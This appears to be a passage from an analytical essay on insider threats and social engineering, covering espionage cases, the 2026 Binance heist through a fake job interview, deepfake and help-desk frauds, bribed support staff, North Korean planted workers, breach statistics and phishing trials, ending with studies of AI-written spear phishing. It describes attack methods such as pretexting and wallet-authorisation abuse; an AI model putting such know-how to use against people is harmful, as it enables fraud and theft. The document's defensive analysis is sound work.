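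Seven of the spies collected their secrets during their normal work, as did most of the nuclear insiders. Camp and Williams conclude that looking for unusual behaviour is probably not enough, because much of what these people did looked like ordinary work. Three spies tried to get material beyond their duties, often by asking colleagues for it as a favour, and this tended to arouse suspicion.

The 1982 sabotage of the Koeberg nuclear power station in South Africa differs from most of these cases. Rodney Wilkinson stole the plant's blueprints while working there as a contractor and took them to the African National Congress (ANC), which was fighting the apartheid government. The ANC encouraged him to carry out the attack himself and trained him for it. He got a second temporary job at the plant, smuggled in mines inside wine decanters, took them to the reactor room through the ventilation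 system and set a 24-hour fuse. Nobody had checked his background or reported his drunkenness at work. His motive was political, so a higher salary probably wouldn't have stopped him.

Camp and Williams chose their ten spies with the help of counterintelligence professionals to illustrate a range of lessons, so "seven out of ten" is not an estimate of how many spies act for money. In larger collections of cases, that share varies over time. A US Defense Department study, described in Schouten (2019), *NC3 Insider Threats*, found that 47% of American spies from 1947 to 1979 acted for money alone. The share rose to 74% in the 1980s and fell to 7% between 1990 and 2007, when 57% acted out of divided loyalties. Watching people's bank accounts, a lesson a security service might have drawn from the Walker case, would not have helped it find many of the spies who came next.

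This also complicates the bribery model, because *m*, the price of a person's reluctance, can be negative for people who want the other side to win. They may help for nothing, or even if it leaves them worse off.

### Missing cases

All these people are known because they were found out, often by luck. According to Robert Gates, then the US deputy national security adviser, informants on the Soviet side had exposed a substantial number of spies. Angry wives reported Walker and Souther. Gates thought in 1989 that more spies were almost certainly still at work.

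Spies who are never caught may be quite different from those who are. Suppose a country has 100 spies who act for money and 100 who act from conviction. If conspicuous spending helps investigators catch half of the first group but only a tenth of the second, the records will contain 50 spies who acted for money and 10 who acted from conviction. A researcher using those records would find that 83% of spies acted for money, when the true figure is 50%.

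Refusals are even less likely to be recorded. Anderson mentions two criminals who tried to get a mathematics student to help them break a bank's cipher. The student went to the police, and the case is on record only because the men were prosecuted. A Marine officer who had served at the US embassy in Moscow said of the KGB's approaches to staff, "The Soviets go after them all". The U.S. Naval Institute's article names a guard who gave in, but nobody seems to have counted those who refused. If five people accepted, the list of convicted spies would look the same whether the KGB had asked ten or five hundred, though the success rate would be very different.

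Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant, reached its target through people, but accounts differ on who they were and whether they were deceived or acted willingly. According to an analysis quoted in Schneier (2013), *More on Stuxnet*, contractors carried it in unwittingly. NL Times' *Netherlands played crucial role in sabotaging Iran's nuclear program* (2019) relays a report in the newspaper *de Volkskrant* that an Iranian engineer recruited by Dutch intelligence brought it in on a USB stick in 2007. In 2024 the same newspaper named a Dutch engineer instead, and Cyber Daily's *Dutch engineer revealed as Stuxnet agent* (2024) reports that he didn't know what the software was. Some of these accounts may concern different versions of Stuxnet.

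Successful codebreaking is even easier to miss, because it may not involve anyone on the victim's side who might confess or quarrel with a spouse. During the Second World War, the British read large numbers of German messages enciphered with the Enigma machine, helped by captured equipment and keys. Smith notes that the commander of the German submarines still didn't know this when the war ended, and that the details became public only in 1974. Someone comparing the known cases in 1970 would have found many spies and very little about Enigma, and might have concluded that codebreaking hardly mattered.

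## Recent cases in which staff were deceived

On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, in what may be the largest financial theft ever. They tricked two engineers into installing malicious software, and Binance's own systems later signed the transfers. There is no sign that the thieves stole a wallet key, and they appear to have had no willing accomplice, unlike the KGB, which had needed a Navy man who was willing to sell keys.

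### From a job interview to the wallets

Binance's initial incident report, published on 3 November, traces the attack back to June. An engineer on the wallet team, whom the report calls Engineer A, was trying to install a popular AI coding tool. He clicked on a malicious search advert and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing other software on Macs (Muncaster, 2026, *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*). The advert made the fake appear above the real version in the search results, according to a person familiar with the incident cited in The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026).

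Binance noticed the infection, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials. That shut the attackers out, but they had already learned his job and who he worked with.

In September, someone posing as a project director used a legitimate job-hunting site to contact another engineer, Engineer B, who was looking for a new job. The impostor had seen from his profile that he worked at Binance. The first interview was a live video call with a supposed HR representative, who shared a social media account full of personal photos and videos to build trust, according to The Register, quoted in Tsai's *Binance Heist* (2026). In the second, the supposed chief executive of the nonexistent company told him to download a coding assignment, and he downloaded it onto his work computer.

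The assignment contained malicious code that ran as he set it up. The code replaced part of a legitimate programming tool with a version that took commands from the attackers' server, and Binance's security software didn't detect it.

No published account describes the attackers deceiving anyone else at Binance. On 20 October they used Engineer B's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of the computers of Engineer A and a third engineer, C, who also worked on the wallets. Onchain Diary's *Binance Hack* points out that Binance's report does not explain how the AI tool helped them do this. It is therefore possible that they tricked one of the wallet engineers again.

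The attackers found a token on Engineer A's computer, a string of characters that Binance's servers accepted as permission to deploy a container (a packaged program). Between 17:15 and 19:56 on 29 October, they logged in to Engineer C's computer, used the credentials stolen from Engineer A to deploy their own container, and started a script that sent commands to the service that signs transfers from Binance's wallets.

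Engineer B apparently had nothing to do with the wallets, which only a limited number of Binance's engineers can access directly, so he was not an operator of this barrier. The discretion that mattered was his freedom to run a stranger's program on a work laptop, which the wallets' designers may never have considered part of the way in. The case also doesn't fit the four-premise argument neatly, because the attackers had to break into two more computers before they reached anything that could open the wallets. Only the last part of their route, from the token to the signatures, was strictly an authorised path.

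### Signatures that nobody intended

The day after the theft, Binance's *Security Incident Update* said the company had found no evidence of a private key leak. The attacker had submitted unauthorised withdrawals from inside a service container. A lawyer quoted in CNA's *Gone in 20 minutes* (2026) suggested that the thieves "may have hijacked the system that tells the vault to release money".

The wallets were hot wallets, meaning they were connected to the internet so that Binance could pay customers quickly. An exchange with millions of customers can't have someone read every withdrawal, so a service signs them automatically. The service evidently treated the attackers' container as a legitimate source of orders. In the earlier example of the finance officer, malicious software had to put a false payment on a screen, and thieves deceived the people approving a transfer at another exchange,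 Bybit, in a similar way in 2025. The Binance attackers didn't need a false screen because the service signed withdrawals without a person's approval.

The thieves took the money in three stages. Between 20:05 and 20:09 UTC, five hot wallets sent them 233.46 million XRP, while others sent about 970,500 SOL and 44.2 million OP (all cryptocurrencies). These first transfers were worth almost $400 million, according to *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026). Binance began investigating after an internal alert about the large transfers, but the thieves then also took $1.4 billion in bitcoin.

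Much of the remaining $4.5 billion or so was taken by a more unusual method. An ordinary Ethereum account needs a fresh signature for each transfer. A feature called EIP-7702 lets the account's owner sign an authorisation that allows a program to act for the account from then on. The attackers used the signing service to authorise their own program to act for one of Binance's hot wallets. The authorisations went through at 20:20, according to an earlier Onchain Diary post based on the public ledger. Four minutes later, a single instruction moved 167,464 ether, $1.6 billion in the dollar-linked token USDT, and dozens of other tokens.

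The thieves had in effect changed the wallet's rules. Suspending customer withdrawals couldn't stop them, because their program no longer depended on Binance's withdrawal system. Binance had to cancel the authorisation itself, which was slow. The wallet used multi-party computation, in which several computers each hold part of what is needed to sign, so a thief who steals only one part can't sign. This also meant that nobody at Binance could cancel the authorisation with a single key, and staff had to work out a procedure during the attack. The last unauthorised transfer went through at 23:56, and Binance cancelled the authorisation at 00:10.

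Dividing the key seems to have slowed the defenders more than the thieves. The thieves sent their orders to a service already set up to combine the parts, while Binance's staff needed to do something nobody had prepared for. Dividing a key still makes sense, because a key kept in one piece would have given the attackers something to steal. But a company that practises only signing may not know how to take a signature back in an emergency.

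Some of the money was recoverable even though the signatures were valid, because the companies that issue dollar-linked tokens can block the tokens at a given address. Bitcoin has no issuer that could do this. The writer Molly White, quoted by Tsai, reports that Tether froze at least $1.567 billion and Circle around $800 million. By 3 November, Binance put the total frozen or intercepted at about $2.85 billion. Binance promised to cover its customers' losses in full.

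### Who did it

Radcliffe reports in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* that on 31 October the FBI said North Korea was responsible for the theft. The bureau linked it to a campaign it calls TraderTraitor, and published a list of addresses so that other companies could refuse the stolen funds. Two days later Kim Yo Jong, speaking for North Korea, denied any role and called the accusation "absurd".

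The methods resemble those in dozens of earlier attacks that investigators have blamed on North Korea, including the theft of about $290 million from the crypto platform Drift earlier in 2026, which also involved fake companies. This resemblance is fairly weak evidence by itself, since fake job interviews are well known and anyone could copy them. The FBI had also been tracking the stolen money with the Secret Service and tax investigators, which could provide stronger evidence. If the FBI is right to blame North Korea, the attacker was a state with the resources to wait and to fail many times.

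### The video call at Arup

In early 2024 Hong Kong police described a fraud against an unnamed multinational company, and in May the British engineering firm Arup confirmed that it was the victim. A finance worker in its Hong Kong office had received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. The worker suspected phishing, but then joined a video call with convincing fakes of the financial officer and several other colleagues. The worker then made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts, totalling HK$200 million, or about $25 million.

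The police account suggests that the call was cruder than it sounds. The fraudsters had prepared the video in advance, using public recordings of the people they imitated. They asked the worker for a self-introduction, gave their instructions and ended the meeting abruptly, with hardly any other interaction. They followed up with messages, emails and one-to-one calls. The fraud came to light about a week after the first contact, when the worker asked head office about the transaction.

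Arup said that none of its internal systems had been compromised. The worker who made the payments was allowed to make them and had discretion over them, and the attackers changed only what the worker believed. This case therefore fits the argument much better than Binance does.

The worker had also been suspicious, but then saw what looked like strong evidence that the message was genuine. Suppose the worker first thought the message was as likely to be fraudulent as genuine. If a real financial officer would certainly appear on a call, but only one fraudster in a thousand could stage one, the call should lower the probability of fraud to about 0.1%. If half of all fraudsters could stage one, the probability should fall only to a third, which is far too high to justify sending $25 million. The worker may have reasoned sensibly but relied on an estimate of fraudsters' abilities that had recently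 become outdated.

Several familiar faces were probably also more convincing than one. Real colleagues could each have objected independently to an improper payment. But one group of fraudsters had made all the faces, so once they could fake one colleague, the others added very little evidence.

### The impostor at Marks and Spencer

Marks and Spencer, a British food and clothing retailer, lost its online shop for about six weeks in 2025 after attackers got into its network. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told a committee of MPs that July that the attackers had got in on 17 April by impersonating a particular person, whose details they had, rather than simply turning up and asking for a new password. He said a third party was also involved in the break-in, but didn't name it.

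The attackers used ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the owner can't read them without paying for the key. They also took customers' personal data. M&S estimated that the attack would cost it about £300 million in operating profit, before insurance and other savings. Norman declined to say whether the company had paid a ransom.

His testimony doesn't make clear exactly what the impostor asked for, or how the person on the other end checked the details. Executives from the Co-op, another British retailer attacked in the same weeks, told the same committee that an attacker had impersonated an employee, answered the security questions and got the employee's account reset. If something similar happened at M&S, it was close to the textbook attack on a help desk.

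Norman called the impersonation sophisticated, and Binance said much the same about its interviewers. Both companies had a reason to say so, because a skilled attacker makes the victim look less careless. But the lies they disclosed took no rare talent. A caller knew an employee's details, which takes some research, and a recruiter was friendly and shared holiday photos.

### What the victims believed

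In all three cases the victim thought the request was ordinary, or at least proper, but the victims differed in whom they thought they were acting for. Engineer B believed he was doing something for himself. Nobody asked him to open anything at Binance, so he had no reason to wonder whether Binance would approve. The Arup worker believed a superior had ordered the payments. Whoever dealt with the M&S impostor presumably believed they were doing the help desk's normal job of helping a colleague.

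These beliefs also made victims less likely to consult anyone. An engineer who is looking for another job is unlikely to ask his security team to check the recruiter's coding test, and a worker who has been told that a transaction is secret has a reason not to mention it to colleagues. The fake job and the secret deal therefore explained the request and also discouraged victims from consulting the people most likely to see through it. An impostor calling a help desk has less need to discourage consultation, because the staff deal with strangers all day and usually settle each request alone.

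Secrecy also makes it harder for staff to protect one another through warnings. Binance says it stopped 57 suspected North Korean cases in 2026, including other fake interviews. But a warning helps only people who connect it with what is happening to them, and Engineer B may have thought of his interviews as private.

### The missing checks

At Arup, the most useful check would have been to hang up and call the financial officer on the number on file. The worker did eventually make a similar check by asking head office, but only after the money had gone.

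The Co-op's security questions tested whether the caller knew certain facts, which an attacker can buy or look up. A call back or a manager's confirmation is harder to fake. But these checks are slower and more annoying, particularly for employees who have lost the registered phone, so companies have a reason to use questions instead.

Stricter identity checks would have helped Binance less, because even a genuine recruiter could have sent Engineer B a test containing malicious code, perhaps without knowing. Engineer B needed a safe place to run the test, such as a computer with no connection to his employer. Developers download and run unfamiliar code as part of their job. Tyler Reguly of the security firm Fortra, quoted by Muncaster, wants tighter control over what staff can download and run, but concedes that developers' laptops are among the hardest to lock down without getting in the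 way of work.

Other checks could have stopped the attack later without relying on Engineer B. A commenter quoted by Tsai argues that the deployment token was a bigger failure than the interview. In the commenter's view, a company of Binance's size should let only an automated build system deploy programs, so that no engineer needs such a token on a laptop. This seems right, though an attacker might then try to slip malicious code into the build system. The signing service could also have refused orders that were unusually large or that handed control of a wallet to an unknown program. Binance says it has since strengthened the risk controls on its wallet services.

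This makes the Binance theft poor evidence that a barrier must depend on human judgment. This particular attack needed Engineer B's mistake, but the loss was so large because the machines after him accepted anything with the right credentials. At Arup, there were far fewer steps between deceiving the worker and getting the money.

### How much skill the attackers needed

According to the argument's fourth premise, cleverer attackers are better at influencing people. These cases support that premise less than their fame suggests, because the deceptions only had to be believable. Real recruiters also contact engineers through job sites, hold video interviews and set coding tests. Once the fake process looked normal, a more charming chief executive would have helped the attackers very little.

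Better tools did matter at Arup, because without the fake video the worker might well have acted on their first suspicion. But the fraudsters didn't need to invent those tools. Arup's chief information officer later tried making a deepfake of himself with free software and said it took about 45 minutes. His version may not have been good enough to fool a colleague, but it suggests that an ordinary criminal could attempt something that once needed a film studio. If so, the technology available to everyone had improved, and the particular attacker's intelligence mattered less.

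The attack at Binance took mostly technical skill. The attackers wrote or bought malware that the company's security software missed, moved from one laptop to two others, and understood the wallets well enough to use EIP-7702 against them. In the AI Security Institute's test of the OpenAI models, each run began on a machine that could already reach the target network, and the fake interviews gave the Binance attackers roughly the same starting point. As AI makes the technical work easier, deceiving a single employee with a work laptop could become more dangerous, even if attackers get no better at lying.

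The attackers' patience contributed at least as much. They lost their first foothold in June and came back three months later, using what they had learned. If the 57 cases that Binance stopped and the one that succeeded were all separate attempts by the same group, the success rate was 1 in 58, or under 2%. If each attempt cost $500,000, which is probably generous for a few fake profiles and some malware, all 58 would cost $29 million, less than 1% of the roughly $3.5 billion still unfrozen in early November. At that price, an attacker doesn't need to be especially persuasive, and a company that stops 98% of attempts can still suffer a record loss.

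## Bribed and planted staff, and how often people are the route

The thieves who robbed Binance in October 2026 got in by tricking engineers into installing malicious software. In 2025, criminals paid staff for customer data from Coinbase, a large American cryptocurrency exchange.

### The Coinbase bribes

Criminals offered cash to Coinbase's overseas customer-support agents, and a small group accepted. According to SecurityWeek, the agents copied data on less than 1% of the customers who trade on the exchange each month. A person familiar with the case told Fortune (2025) that the criminals had also targeted other outsourcing companies, sometimes successfully. Coinbase customers have sued TaskUs, an outsourcing company, for negligence, which says the claims have no merit.

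Coinbase's *Notice of Data Breach* lists what the agents may have taken, including names, addresses, phone numbers, images of passports and driving licences, account balances and transaction histories. The agents did not get passwords, private keys or anything else that would have given the criminals direct access to an account.

The criminals therefore had no direct access to the wallets. But customers can send money from their own accounts, and the criminals paid bribes for customer data so that they could pose as Coinbase staff and persuade customers to send them money. A caller who knows a customer's balance and latest transactions sounds much more like a real employee than one who doesn't.

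On 11 May the criminals told Coinbase what data they had and demanded $20 million. Coinbase had already caught and fired the agents. It refused to pay and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to the criminals' arrest and conviction. Fortune (2025) reported that Coinbase expected to spend between $180 million and $400 million on repairs and customer refunds, and TechRadar's *Are employees to blame for rise in insider access threats?* later put the cost at about $360 million. Paying the much smaller ransom would not have recovered money that customers had already sent, and Coinbase could not have checked that the criminals had deleted every copy of the data.

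Coinbase opened a new support centre in the United States, tightened monitoring at all its support sites and spent more on detecting insiders. Better monitoring should raise the price of a bribe. Coinbase also added compulsory scam warnings and identity checks on large withdrawals from flagged accounts.

It also told customers that it would never phone them with instructions to move their money. This rule, like calling back on a known number, works no matter how convincing the caller is, as long as the customer remembers it.

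Coinbase's notice doesn't include the number of agents who refused the money, so the success rate of the bribery attempts is as uncertain as that of the KGB's approaches to embassy staff.

### Workers under false identities

North Korea gets many of its own people hired for remote jobs abroad. The worker applies under a stolen or forged identity, and once hired, has the employer send a laptop to an address in the country where the worker claims to live. An accomplice there keeps it running alongside many others, in what investigators call a laptop farm. The worker controls the laptop from abroad, sometimes through a small device that relays the display and keystrokes over the internet, so the employer sees someone who seems to be working from home. The wages help to pay for North Korea's weapons programmes.

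Many of these workers do the job they were hired to do. Specialists interviewed for Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* said that some employers had counted them among their best recent recruits. Verizon found that most of the activity was meant to earn wages, and it lacked the data to confirm suggestions that the workers also help state hackers get in. Most planted workers may therefore never try to get past security controls, but they have legitimate access and could misuse it if ordered to.

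The Hacker News' *North Korean Job Fraud Expands Beyond IT Into Healthcare and Sales* (2026) describes several cases investigated by the security company Huntress. In February 2026, an Australian healthcare company learned that three of its employees were probably North Koreans posing as Chinese. Two of their passports looked suspiciously alike, and the bills they had submitted as proof of address contained odd wording. A rule requiring two people to approve each payment might not have protected the company, because both approvers could have been plants.

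In another case, a salesperson hired 13 days earlier had apparently used the identity of a real person, whose details police had posted online after an arrest, with a different face substituted. An employer who checked only that the named person existed would have found nothing wrong. Planted workers have to deceive the employer to get the job and its credentials, but after that they use real accounts.

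Verizon estimates that North Korean IT workers have used about 15,000 stolen identities, with three to five per worker. That implies 3,000 to 5,000 workers, though Verizon stresses that the estimate is rough. On 13 October 2026, the authorities announced that the FBI had seized nearly 200 laptops and other devices in raids across Texas, and that prosecutors had charged 14 people with helping the scheme from inside the United States (Geller, 2026, *Feds crack down on North Korean IT-worker schemes with new raids*). If each device served one worker, the raids disrupted well under a tenth of the workforce that Verizon's figures imply. Accomplices are still a sensible target, because police can reach them and the scheme needs somebody to look after the laptops.

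### Advertisements for insiders

Criminals also look for insiders on forums and messaging apps. *Criminal recruiters want people on your payroll* (Pogorelec, 2026) summarises a study in which the security company Intel 471 examined 85 records of this trade. Of these, 45 concerned recruitment, 15 were claims to have an insider's access or abilities, and 12 advertised services that supposedly relied on an insider. Some recruiters wanted phone-company staff who could move a customer's number to another SIM card, for example, or transport workers who could find or reroute shipments. Others wanted people who would apply for a job at a chosen company and misuse it once hired, so criminals can recruit people to plant as well as existing staff to bribe.

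Flashpoint, another security company, counted far more activity, with 12,653 posts in July 2026 alone, only 1,132 of them unique, according to TechRadar. About three-quarters of the unique posts came from self-described insiders with something to sell. In Intel 471's much smaller sample, recruitment was more common than claims and services combined. The two companies may watch different forums or classify posts differently, and neither result settles whether willing employees outnumber the criminals looking for them.

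Both companies counted posts rather than completed deals. A seller may have no access and plan to disappear with the deposit. Some participants proposed having a third party hold the money in escrow until the insider delivers, which suggests that they worry about this too. A real insider may also lose their nerve or fail to find a buyer. On the other hand, a criminal who approaches an employee privately leaves no post to count.

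Verizon looked at offers from brokers who sell access to hacked networks. An ordinary account typically cost about $700 and an administrator's about $1,300. A criminal who doesn't care which company to attack has little reason to pay an employee $50,000 for the same access. But brokers can sell only the access they have, so a criminal targeting a particular company may still need an insider.

Blackmail is even harder to count. NetClean, a company that contributes data to Verizon's report, found that about 1 in 500 employees had opened extremist, exploitative or similarly compromising material on a work computer. That is an estimate of how many people might be vulnerable to blackmail, and nobody knows how many of them blackmailers have approached.

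### What the breach counts include

Verizon's 2026 report covers more than 22,000 data breaches between November 2024 and October 2025, each a confirmed case of data reaching someone unauthorised. Verizon found a "human element" in 62% of them, but that doesn't mean attackers deceived or bribed someone in all of those breaches.

DomainTools reproduces the breakdown from Verizon's previous edition, which found that 60% of breaches involved people. Abuse of credentials such as passwords featured in 32% of breaches, phishing and other social engineering in 23%, mistakes in 14%, and staff interacting with malicious software in 7%. These categories overlap, so they add up to more than 60%. Credential abuse, the largest category, is the least clearly human, because an attacker may have got a password by deceiving its owner, but may also have guessed it or found it in an old leak.

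Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2024) removed malicious insiders from its count of breaches involving the human element, because the figure was meant to show what security training could affect, and training can't correct someone who intends to steal. The human element figure that year was 68%, and would have been 76% with malicious insiders included. Under the newer definition, a breach caused only by bribed support agents does not count as involving the human element.

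The 2026 report's narrower figures are more useful for comparing routes:

| What Verizon counted | Share of breaches |
|---|---|
| Software flaw as the first step | 31% |
| Phishing as the first step | 16% |
| Credential abuse as the first step | 13% |
| Pretexting as the first step | 6% |
| Credential abuse at any step | 39% |
| Misuse of access by insiders | just under 4% |

The figures for first steps and credential abuse leave out breaches due to staff mistakes or insider misuse. Phishing and pretexting (deceiving someone in a live exchange, such as a phone call to a help desk) were together the first step in about 22% of the remaining breaches, a smaller share than software flaws. The figure for credential abuse as a first step would have been 16% if Verizon had not begun to list pretexting separately.

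In 60% of breaches involving insider misuse, the motive was convenience, as when employees email company files to themselves so they can work at home. The motive was money in about a third, and these made up about 1% of all breaches.

Companies that investigate breaches for clients report a larger role for deception. Unit 42, the incident-response arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that 36% of its cases between May 2024 and May 2025 began with social engineering. Part of the difference from Verizon's 22% is probably because Unit 42 counts malicious search results and adverts, which made up 12% of its social engineering cases. Removing them would still leave about 32%, so the two organisations probably also see different kinds of victim.

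Not every successful deception in Unit 42's caseload led to a serious loss. One attacker rang a help desk repeatedly over several days, learned a little about its procedures each time, and eventually got an employee's login reset. Security staff contained the intrusion shortly after the attacker logged in, because the login came from an unusual place. In another case, an impostor talked a help desk into a reset, and no later check stopped the theft of more than 350 gigabytes of data.

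### Why the counts can't rank people against barriers

The share of breaches that come through people depends on how often attackers try each route as well as how often it works. Suppose attackers try to deceive 100,000 employees and succeed with 220, while 310 of their 1,000 attacks on software succeed. People are the route in 220 of 530 breaches, or about 42%, but an attempt on a person works only 0.22% of the time, compared with 31% for an attempt on software. If the same breaches had come from 1,000 attempts on people and 100,000 on software, the share would still be 42%, but people would be by far the weaker point.

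Nobody has a full count of attempts. Verizon has data from security filters on about 3.7 billion emails, but the filters blocked those attacks before an employee could fall for them. People who refuse a suspicious caller or a bribe often don't report it, as in the spy cases.

Most of the barriers in these breaches were also ordinary software, often with known flaws. In 2025, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in their systems that were on a US government list of flaws under active attack, and the usual time to a complete fix was 43 days. The high share of breaches that began with a software flaw is therefore weak evidence about the security of a well-built vault or cipher. People also decided when to install those fixes, but Verizon's human element does not include those decisions, so the division between human and technical breaches is partly a convention.

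Verizon calls its data "a sample of convenience". Its margin of error of 0.9 percentage points covers only random error, and changes in who supplies the data can matter much more. Breaches in Verizon's category for staff mistakes fell from 25% of the total in the 2024 report to 8% in the 2026 one, probably more because the sources changed than because employees became more careful. The 2024 report had added several bodies that receive legally required breach notices, which tend to reveal mistakes, and the 2026 report used a large amount of data about ransomware gangs and extortion campaigns.

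Malicious insiders are probably undercounted, because they use access they are supposed to have. Verizon says that reviewing departing employees' recent activity has exposed many breaches, so employers who don't do these reviews may be missing similar cases. Unit 42's sample has a different bias, since it contains only organisations that called in Unit 42.

Several of the publishers also sell defences. Unit 42 recommends identity-monitoring tools of a kind that its parent company sells, and Flashpoint recommends monitoring criminal forums, a service it sells. This gives them a reason to choose definitions and headlines that make the threat look large, though it doesn't make their counts false. Verizon sells security services too, but its low figure for malicious insiders would do little to help sell tools for catching them.

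Companies sometimes publish how many infiltration attempts they stopped, but they can't count the infiltrators they hired without noticing. According to Verizon, Amazon said in 2025 that it had stopped more than 1,800 attempts by North Korean workers to infiltrate the company, partly by detecting a 110-millisecond delay in their typing.

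## Field experiments on phishing

Counts of breaches miss most of the people who ignored a phishing email, but experiments can include them. An employer sends harmless fake phishing emails to a known number of staff and records who clicks, so researchers can work out what share of the staff clicked. The employer usually sets its spam filter to let the emails through, so the results show how people respond to phishing emails that reach them.

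### Training at UC San Diego Health

Some of the best evidence on training comes from UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organisation that sent fake phishing emails to 19,789 employees over eight months in 2023. Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed the results in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*. Each employee got about one email a month, from a set of ten, and clicking on the link counted as a failure.

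The organisation randomly divided the employees into five groups of about 3,950. In four of them, anyone who clicked a phishing link saw a training page immediately. One group got general tips, another got tips about the particular email they had fallen for, and the other two got interactive question-and-answer versions of these. The fifth group got no training, and those who clicked saw only an error message.

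The trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the untrained group, a difference that was statistically significant but very small compared with the differences between emails. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, whereas almost 31% clicked on one about the vacation policy. Training hardly affected clicks on the vacation email: 31% of the untrained group clicked on it, as did between 30% and 32% of each trained group.

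Employees saw the training only after clicking, so many people in the trained groups had not yet seen any when a given email arrived. The 1.7-point difference therefore measures the programme as the employer ran it, and may understate how much the training helps someone who studies it. But few people studied it, as more than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds and employees completed only 24% of them.

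People who completed an interactive session had 19% lower odds of clicking later than people who were offered one but did not complete it. Ho and colleagues think the training may have taught them something, because completing a static page brought no such benefit. However, completing the interactive version meant answering every question, so the employees who did so may already have been more careful.

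Employees also had to take a separate security course every year. Those who had taken it within the past month clicked about as often as those who were overdue, which suggests that taking the course recently gives no extra protection. The trial had no group that had never taken the course, so it can't show whether the course helps at all.

By the eighth month, 56% of employees had clicked at least once, up from 9.7% in the first month. The clicks were spread across many employees, not just a few unusually gullible ones. Employees clicked on roughly one email in eight. If they had all been equally likely to click on any given email, a little over 60% would have clicked at least once, which is not far above the real figure. Hundreds of people first clicked on the eighth email, so retraining only those who had already failed would have missed them.

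### Warnings and reports at a large company

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Capkun, 2022) reports an experiment by ETH Zurich researchers at a company with more than 56,000 employees in logistics, finance, transport and IT. Over 15 months from July 2019, the company sent eight fake phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees. About 32% of these employees clicked at least once, and about 25% did something dangerous, such as typing a password into a fake website or enabling macros (small programs inside a document).

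Half of the employees saw a training page if they fell for an email. This group clicked on 6.1% of the emails, compared with 5.2% for the untrained half, so the training seems to have made employees slightly more likely to click. One possible reason is that the page reassured them. In a questionnaire afterwards, 43% of the respondents who remembered the page said that seeing it made them feel safe, perhaps because they thought the company was protecting them from bad emails.

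Training lowered the click rate by 1.7 percentage points in San Diego and raised it by 0.9 points in this trial. Neither trial tested training that people had to finish after a mistake, which might work better. But the voluntary training that many companies buy has at best a small effect.

Warnings did much more. The company put a notice on top of the fake emails for two-thirds of the employees, telling them that the message looked suspicious. These employees clicked on about 3.5% of the emails, compared with about 10% for those who saw no warning. A longer warning that gave reasons worked no better than a short one. The effect may be smaller in ordinary use because the company put these warnings only on its own fake emails, so employees could learn that a warning always meant a fake. A real filter also flags some legitimate messages, and people may come to ignore its warnings.

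The company also gave employees a button for reporting suspicious emails. They reported about 9% of the fake ones and kept reporting throughout the 15 months. About 10% of the reports arrived within five minutes of the email, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate that if an attacker sent the same email to 100 employees, between 8 and 25 would report it, and a report would very probably arrive within five minutes.

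That is a little optimistic at the lower end. If each report has a 10% chance of arriving within five minutes, the chance of at least one arriving that early is only 57% with eight reports, compared with 93% with 25. Within half an hour, the chance is about 94% even with eight reports.

Checking the reports took the IT department little work, because a second, stricter filter sorted them first and left about one and a half emails a day to examine by hand. In the last five months the reports also revealed 252 real phishing campaigns, which had sent the company 28,830 emails in total.

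### Whether one click is enough

An attacker who emails a whole company may need only one person to make a mistake. As in the earlier example of an attacker trying twenty operators, if each of n people independently clicks with probability p, the chance of at least one click is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With a click rate of p = 0.02 and n = 200 recipients, the chance of at least one click is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. Halving the click rate to 1% would lower the chance only to 87%, and to get it below 10% the company would need a click rate of about 1 in 1,900.

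A small benefit from training gives little protection against an attacker who can email many people. Suppose training lowers the click rate from 13% to 11.3%, roughly as it did in San Diego. For a team of 20, the chance of at least one click then falls from 94% to 91%.

The formula assumes that people click independently, which is often wrong. Suppose one phishing email in five suits a company's staff and gets 10% of them to click, while the other four fool nobody. The average click rate is 2%, but the chance that a given email to 200 people gets any clicks is only about 20%. In San Diego, however, even the weakest email got about 90 clicks from 4,931 people. An attacker can also send a different email the following week.

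The same arithmetic helps the defenders, because one report may be enough to raise the alarm. If each of 200 recipients has a 9% chance of reporting an email, somebody almost certainly will. The outcome then depends on whether the security team acts on the report before the attacker exploits a click. Reporting helps less when the attacker approaches only one person. The engineer at Binance who was secretly interviewing for another job had no colleagues who had received the same coding test.

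Clicking on a phishing link is often not enough to compromise a system, because security software checks links and blocks automatic downloads (Malloy and Tegawende, 2026, *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents*). The victim usually has to do something more, such as typing in a password.

The ETH Zurich trial recorded this second step, which followed 73% of the clicks. That figure is probably too high. For the three emails with attachments, the company could detect only people who enabled macros, not those who just opened the file. It also didn't check whether the passwords people typed were real. The San Diego trial recorded only clicks.

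Even a real password may be useless to the attacker, for example if the company uses logins that cannot be phished. Suppose each of 200 people has a 2% chance of clicking, three-quarters of those who click type in a password, and one password in ten is useful to the attacker. The chance of getting at least one useful password is then about 26%, compared with a 98% chance of at least one click. The one-in-ten figure is invented, and no phishing trial can measure it, since the researchers can't attack the employer's network.

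Who counts toward n depends on what the attacker wants. If only five people can open a vault and each has a 2% chance of falling for a phishing email, the attacker has about a 10% chance of fooling at least one of them. But the attacker may be able to start with someone else, as the Binance thieves did.

### AI-written emails in real inboxes

Spear phishing, which tailors the message to a particular person or group, used to take too much work to do on a large scale. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can now do most of that work. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), an early field study at a large university, looked at emails that seemed to come from inside the organisation but were not tailored to individuals. It found that AI-written emails could work as well as those written by people.

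In *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary and tailored phishing emails on 101 people. Of those who got an ordinary email, 12% clicked. The rate was 54% for tailored emails written by human experts, 54% for those written entirely by AI, and 56% for those written by AI with human help.

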